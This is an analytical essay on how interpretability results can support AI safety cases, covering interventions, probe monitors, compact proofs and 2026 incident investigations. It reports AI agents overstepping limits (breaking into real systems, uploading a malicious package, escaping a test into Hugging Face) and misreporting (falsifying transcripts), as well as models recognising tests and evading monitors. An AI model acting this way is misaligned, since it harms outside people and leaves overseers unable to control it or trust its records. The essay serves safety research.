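A failed test refutes an explanation only if the explanation implies that the test should succeed. Yavuz's experiment with questions about capital cities shows how two tests can disagree without either being wrong. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other questions also had almost no effect, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The model therefore needs the neurons' usual output, but the experiment gives no evidence that they store the answer to a particular question.

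Circuit scores can conflict for a similar reason. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing connection from a circuit's parts gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the connections in the circuit. A claim about particular connections needs the second, stricter test.

Explanations may also differ because they describe a network at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an explanation of itself, so a more abstract account of the same circuit adds to that explanation rather than competing with it.

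The conflict is more serious when both results bear on the same claim. An explanation that assigns a variable to a state is wrong about that state if swapping it under suitable conditions doesn't have the predicted effect. The claim that a circuit is complete is false if the network can do the task without it, although the circuit may still be sufficient. Success on a random network discredits the score but leaves the explanation untested.

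| Pattern | Likeliest reading | Published instance | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions agree, but interventions fail | The algorithm is wrong, or its variables are somewhere else | An algorithm for the equality task that is always right but had an IIA near 50% in every layer | Check that swapping the whole state there has an effect, then search other places. Reject the algorithm if it fails everywhere |
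| Interventions pass, but they also pass on a random network | The alignment map does the computation, so the score is not evidence | Flexible maps that reached 100% IIA for IOI on untrained Pythia models | Use a linear map, new names and whole-state patching at the same place |
| A circuit passes ablation but fails completeness | The circuit can do the task but leaves out backup parts | The 13-head IOI circuit, which lacks the backup name movers | Find what takes over when the main parts are gone, add it, and repeat with new sets of removed parts |
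| Two explanations pass everything | The network has redundant routes, or the tests are too weak to separate the explanations | Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits with 4.1% overlap | Choose an intervention for which they predict different results. If none is available, report both |
| Zero ablation has an effect, but resampling doesn't | The network needs a nearly constant signal from these parts | Yavuz's 12 neurons for questions about capitals | Replace the activations with their average, then with values from a different kind of task |

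## What a safety case could rely on

Two circuits that both perform indirect object identification (IOI) are a serious obstacle to showing that GPT-2 small has no other way of producing its answers, but not to predicting those answers. A safety case must state its conclusion and every step that leads to it, so whoever writes one has to choose between such aims.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

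*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot carry out this kind of cyberattack". Evidence establishes a fact, such as that the model failed in all 500 attempts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it would have to include reasons why an attacker with more time or better prompts would also fail.

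Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for offering evidence that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. For explanations of a network's internals, that argument is usually the hard part. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% may be a sound measurement, but it doesn't show that the network uses the variable if the score came from the flexibility of the alignment map.

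Lee and colleagues include mechanistic evidence and formal methods among seven families of evidence, so an explanation can directly support a claim in a safety case. An explanation can also be part of a safeguard, such as a monitor that reads activations. The safety case then needs a separate claim about how well the safeguard works.

Explanations can also undermine other evidence. Shone and Dunlap examined models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The training lowered the models' scores on tests of that knowledge, but analysis of the neurons suggested that most of the training methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. If so, anyone who based a safety case on the test scores would have wrongly concluded that the models no longer had the knowledge.

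Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that developers now mostly write AI safety cases about finished models. A developer tests the model, finds no problem and concludes that it is safe to deploy. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but their case for safety rests on decisions made throughout the design. Interpretability evidence from a finished model has the same weakness, because it may reveal a mechanism without showing why training produced it or whether the next training run will produce it too.

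### What different claims demand

The claim "this caused that incident" concerns a single event. Investigators need to show that the model would have acted differently without the supposed cause, and that rival causes don't explain the behaviour equally well. They know what the model read and did, so their explanation doesn't have to generalise. The natural test is to intervene on the supposed cause in the incident's own context. Even if the test succeeds, there may be other causes, because removing any one of several conditions can be enough to prevent an event.

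The claim "this monitor detects X at a stated rate" depends more on labelled examples than on an explanation. One common monitor is a probe trained on activations. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes papers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind on making probes ready for production. Probes need almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations.

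An evaluator judging a probe needs to know its detection rate, its false-alarm rate and how common its target is. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 99% of harmful conversations but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million conversations, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real, which is good enough for choosing conversations to examine more closely but not for blocking users automatically.

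Explaining how a monitor works matters when deployment differs from the test. A probe may detect deception through a feature that only happens to accompany it in the test prompts, and then miss deception that lacks this feature. Interventions can help by showing whether the model itself uses what the probe reads.

The claim that the model has no harmful aim covers every input the model could receive and every part of the network that could influence its actions. Finding harmless mechanisms, however many, cannot establish this claim, because a single harmful one would refute it.

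| Evidence | "This caused that incident" | "This monitor detects X at a stated rate" | "The model has no harmful aim" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction agreement | Suggests a cause to test | Doesn't replace labelled examples of X | Hardly affected by rare behaviour |
| Causal basis alignment | Shows whether what drives a reading also drives the output | Gives some reason to expect the monitor to work on new inputs | Can miss whatever the lens doesn't use |
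| Interchange interventions | Strong in the incident's own context, if compared with whole-state patching | Shows whether the monitor reads a variable the model uses | Cover only the variables swapped |
| Ablation and completeness | Show whether a part was necessary in that context | Show whether the model can do X without the signal the monitor reads | Closest to what the claim needs, but only for the inputs tested |
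| Mathematical proof | Rarely needed | Could limit the number of misses if X has an exact definition | Would be enough if someone could define the aim and complete the proof |

### Why the absence of an aim is hard to show

A model may pursue an aim only under a condition that no test includes. If the condition is a password of ten random lowercase letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and testers almost certainly won't try the right one. Random testing can show that harmful behaviour is rare on inputs like those tested, but a rare action may still be catastrophic.

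An explanation could in principle avoid this problem, because someone who understood the weights might find the mechanism that checks for the password without knowing the password. This works only if the explanation covers that mechanism. Suppose an explanation captures 99% of the variance in 4,096-dimensional activations. The missing 1% could include about 40 directions of average variance. A direction that becomes active only when the password appears adds almost nothing to the variance, so an explanation could omit it and still score 99.99%. Loss recovered and the usual circuit scores have the same weakness, because they are averages over ordinary inputs.

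To rule out a harmful aim, researchers would therefore also need to show that the unexplained remainder can't produce harmful actions. Testing the remainder on ordinary inputs doesn't show this.

A search for harmful aims that finds nothing is useful evidence if researchers know how often it finds aims that are there. Suppose they start with a 10% chance that the model has a harmful aim. They plant such aims in test models, and their search finds 80% of them. If the search then finds nothing in the real model, the chance falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. But aims that arise on their own may be harder to find than planted ones. If the search would find only 20% of those, the chance falls only to about 8%.

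Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains an argument of this kind. It considers pervasive severe misalignment separately from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It supports the claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely with four subclaims, which concern earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the training of the models in question, and the results of an alignment assessment. Each subclaim is more cautious than the conclusion, using "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". For unknown context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic claims that the expected harm is low, not that such misalignment is absent.

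Combining several weak lines of evidence is reasonable, but its value depends on whether they could fail together. Two methods that each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time will both miss it 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 20% of the time if their errors have a common cause. A model that recognises tests could make several methods fail at once, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument.

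### An example chain of claims

Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent change its software without a person reading every change. The company claims that the agent will rarely get a deliberate security flaw into a release, and supports this claim with a probe meant to detect signs that the agent is deceiving its reviewers.

| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's activations show whether it is deceiving a reviewer | The probe separates honest runs from deceptive ones | The probe may read something else that differs between the runs, such as the prompt's wording |
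| The agent uses this information when it deceives | Swapping it changes the agent's behaviour, and so does whole-state patching at the same place | The swap may work through a pathway that is normally inactive |
| The probe catches 95% of deliberate flaws and flags 0.1% of honest changes | It caught 285 flaws in 300 deceptive test runs | All the runs may come from a few models that researchers trained to deceive |
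| These rates also apply to deception that arises in deployment | No direct evidence | The agent may deceive without using the representation the probe reads |
| A person stops flagged changes before release | Reviewers caught them in practice drills | After many false alarms, reviewers may stop looking carefully |

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the rates also apply in deployment. The company has no real examples of the behaviour it fears, so it has to rely on examples it made. If six trained models produced the 300 runs, and each model always deceives in the same way, the effective sample size is closer to six than to 300. If the agent attempted ten deliberate flaws a year, a 95% detection rate would miss an average of half a flaw, while a 50% rate would miss five. The company can't determine from the laboratory evidence which of these rates to expect.

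An ablation would test this link more directly. Researchers could erase the direction the probe reads and see whether the trained models can still plant flaws. If the models can, the agent may have another way to deceive that the probe can't detect. If they can't, the company has better evidence, though only about these models.

A longer chain of claims is also less likely to be true in full. If each of the five claims has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59%. The company could strengthen its case by relying less on the explanation, for instance by having a person read every change to security-critical code.

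### Compact proofs

An explanation can also help prove a guarantee about a network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained one-layer transformers with a single attention head to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works.

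According to their explanation, the head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A compact proof uses the weights to calculate how well this works in the worst case, without running every input. The following steps use invented numbers:

1. For some group of inputs, the weights show that the largest number always receives at least 80% of the attention.
2. If it received all the attention, the right answer would lead any other by at least 10 logits.
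3. If the other numbers received all the attention, they could put a wrong answer ahead by at most 20 logits.
4. The right answer therefore leads by at least 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 logits, so the network is right on every input in the group.

If the proof could show only that the largest number receives at least 60% of the attention, the calculation would give 6 − 8 = −2. The proof would then have to count the whole group as errors, even if the network got every input in it right. The total for all the groups is a lower bound on accuracy.

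Gross and colleagues developed 102 proof strategies and tested the approach on networks trained from 151 random starting points and with four input lengths. For inputs of four numbers, checking every input showed an average accuracy of about 99.9%. Proofs whose computation grew with the cube of the number of possible values (64) still guaranteed accuracy well above 90%. Faster proofs guaranteed roughly 80% or less, although the networks were just as accurate.

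A wrong explanation makes the guarantee weaker but never false, because the proof uses the network's actual weights. This is a major advantage over the other tests, which a wrong explanation can pass. A short proof with a tight bound is better evidence of understanding than a tight bound alone, since checking every input gives the tightest bound without requiring any understanding. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

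The main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. A trained weight matrix consists of the pattern the explanation describes plus many small deviations that look like noise. A proof has to cover the case where these deviations all push towards the wrong answer. If 100 of them can each change a logit by 0.1, the worst case is a change of 10, although independent deviations would typically add up to about 1. In a network with many layers, these worst cases compound until the guarantee is useless.

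Later work has extended compact proofs to other small networks. An MLP's non-linear steps are hard to bound without checking every input. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip et al., 2024) explains the MLP of a modular addition network as approximating an integral, and uses this to bound its behaviour. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine permutations of five objects. Their proofs took about a third as long as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for a large share of the networks. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, which suggests that those explanations had missed something important.

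All these networks have a single layer and a task with an exact right answer. A proof about a language model would also need an exact statement to prove, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful aim. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a less strict standard that treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. This avoids adding up worst cases, but it gives an estimate that later findings can overturn rather than a guarantee.

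### What investigators relied on after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises, and said this happened because the models believed the systems were simulated. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic concluded that this explanation had been too strong because it relied only on the models' own statements. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software while repeatedly describing the internet it was accessing as a simulation.

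The best evidence about causes came from editing the transcripts and rerunning the models. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Its written doubts therefore had little influence on its actions. It stopped using the original route to upload the package only when a tool's output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it searched for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

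In another incident, an internal research model's behaviour depended much more on its written belief about whether the situation was real. It stood down in every run when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, in no runs when the statement called the internet simulated, and in 5.5% of runs without any such statement. These interventions changed the text the models read, so they can support a claim about what in the context affected the behaviour, but they don't identify the mechanism inside the network.

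Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in the activations. It used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in words, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

| Reading | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Template lens shows words such as "probably" while Mythos 5 calls its environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched control text |
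| NLA says "this is real" while Mythos 5 calls its environment simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | The surrounding text doesn't question the simulation |
| NLA says that Mythos 5 is rationalising in answers to follow-up questions | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | The signal appears in at least 3 of 5 repeated descriptions |
| NLA says that the internal model is rationalising in answers to follow-up questions | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | Same rule, and no reliable signal in answers where the model chose to stop |

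Anthropic rightly regards these results as only weakly suggestive. The template lens has a proper comparison, but the difference is small. The check on the "this is real" readings makes it unlikely that the NLA simply copied nearby words, but interpreting the 19% also requires knowing how often the NLA gives the same reading for environments that really are simulated.

Repeating a description tests whether it is stable, but a stable description can still be false. Anthropic also points out an innocent interpretation, that the model was writing an argument for continuing and the NLA described that text. The comparison group for the internal model may have been too small to be useful. Of 225 answers in which that model said it wouldn't attack real targets, it continued in 210 and stopped in 15. If those 15 were the comparison group and the true rate of the signal was the same in both groups,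 the researchers would have had about a 48% chance of seeing no signal in the 15.

Another reason for caution is that NLAs first learn to write from a language model's guesses about what another model is thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced these guesses with implausible statements in a test on Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA trained this way rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Words such as "rationalising" may therefore partly reflect how the NLA learned to write.

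To show that a hidden doubt mattered, researchers would need to change the relevant activation and see whether the model's behaviour changed. Anthropic trusts its models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than its interpretability results, because researchers have more experience with the first two. This is reasonable for now, but the evidence Anthropic trusts most also depends most on the model's honesty.

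Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. When AISI replayed the scenario in its own investigation, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

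Outside investigators may have no access to a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Its investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations. Claims about why the agents acted as they did therefore rest largely on records that the agents had tried to alter.

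### Monitors in production

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that tools for turning activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. They are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team wants to improve them quickly because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found this for Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

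A safety case can use an unreliable monitor as an additional layer. If the monitor catches 30% of the harmful actions that every other safeguard misses, it prevents 30% of the remaining failures. The safety case needs evidence for that 30%, measured on actions the other safeguards actually miss, because even a monitor with a high overall detection rate adds no protection if it catches only what they already catch.

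Monitors that read activations may be especially useful when a model's written reasoning is misleading. Anthropic found that newer monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The classifiers Anthropic uses to block cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents it examined in depth. But three successes are weak evidence for a general rate, since even if the incidents were independent, a monitor that catches only 37% of such incidents would have a 5% chance of catching all three.

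### Whether full explanation is necessary

The argument for explaining networks completely is strongest when the claim is that something, such as a harmful aim, is absent. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that complete explanation is more realistic than many people think. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model had seemed interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. However, understanding what individual neurons do does not amount to understanding everything they do together, and the measurements on 23 open language models suggest that weak activations, which are harder to describe, often matter too.

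Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team at Google DeepMind has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems, and it measures progress with experiments. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

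Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* uses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model sometimes recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This showed, without a complete account of the model, that the original results were too optimistic.

NLAs also do well by this standard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with an NLA found the root cause more often than agents using the baseline methods, and they could do so without seeing the training data that caused the misalignment. An NLA's descriptions can help an investigator even if many of their details are false, provided that other evidence confirms the conclusion.

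*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability tools by whether they improve a chosen measure of performance. Such a measure can improve for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system, which helps users without being faithful, would score very well on one. Measurable tasks also cover only the failures that researchers have thought of. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton, for example, couldn't have planned research on mechanics around its later applications.

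Nanda's standard is the right one for a claim about a monitor, because that claim is about measured performance. It can also work for a claim about an incident if the tests include interventions that distinguish the possible causes. It doesn't work for the claim that a model has no harmful aim, since success on known tasks leaves unknown mechanisms untested. Complete explanations would help with that claim, but nobody has one for a current language model. Until someone does, developers can make a better case for a weaker claim, for example that expected harm is low with particular safeguards in place.

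Assurance specialists also ask whether the people who approve a system understand the case for it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a well-written safety case used to be good evidence that its authors understood the system, but that pressure to decide quickly and the use of AI to write safety cases have weakened that connection.

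They propose that decision-makers show that they understand the decision, how it was framed, the system in its setting and the argument for its safety. For each of these, a decision-maker should be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. In the coding agent example, an assessor might ask what would happen to the probe's detection rate after the company retrained the agent, and a manager who could only repeat the 95% figure would fail.

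Barrett and colleagues accept an incomplete explanation if its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision and someone has identified them and justified their use. Decision-makers also have to record what they don't understand and whether it matters. For the coding agent, they would record that the agent may be able to deceive without using the representation the probe reads.

The proposal is at an early stage. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and the exercise led them to improve both the safety argument and the system. They also devised tests for decision-makers, but nobody has taken them yet, so there is no evidence that the tests can distinguish understanding from a rehearsed answer.
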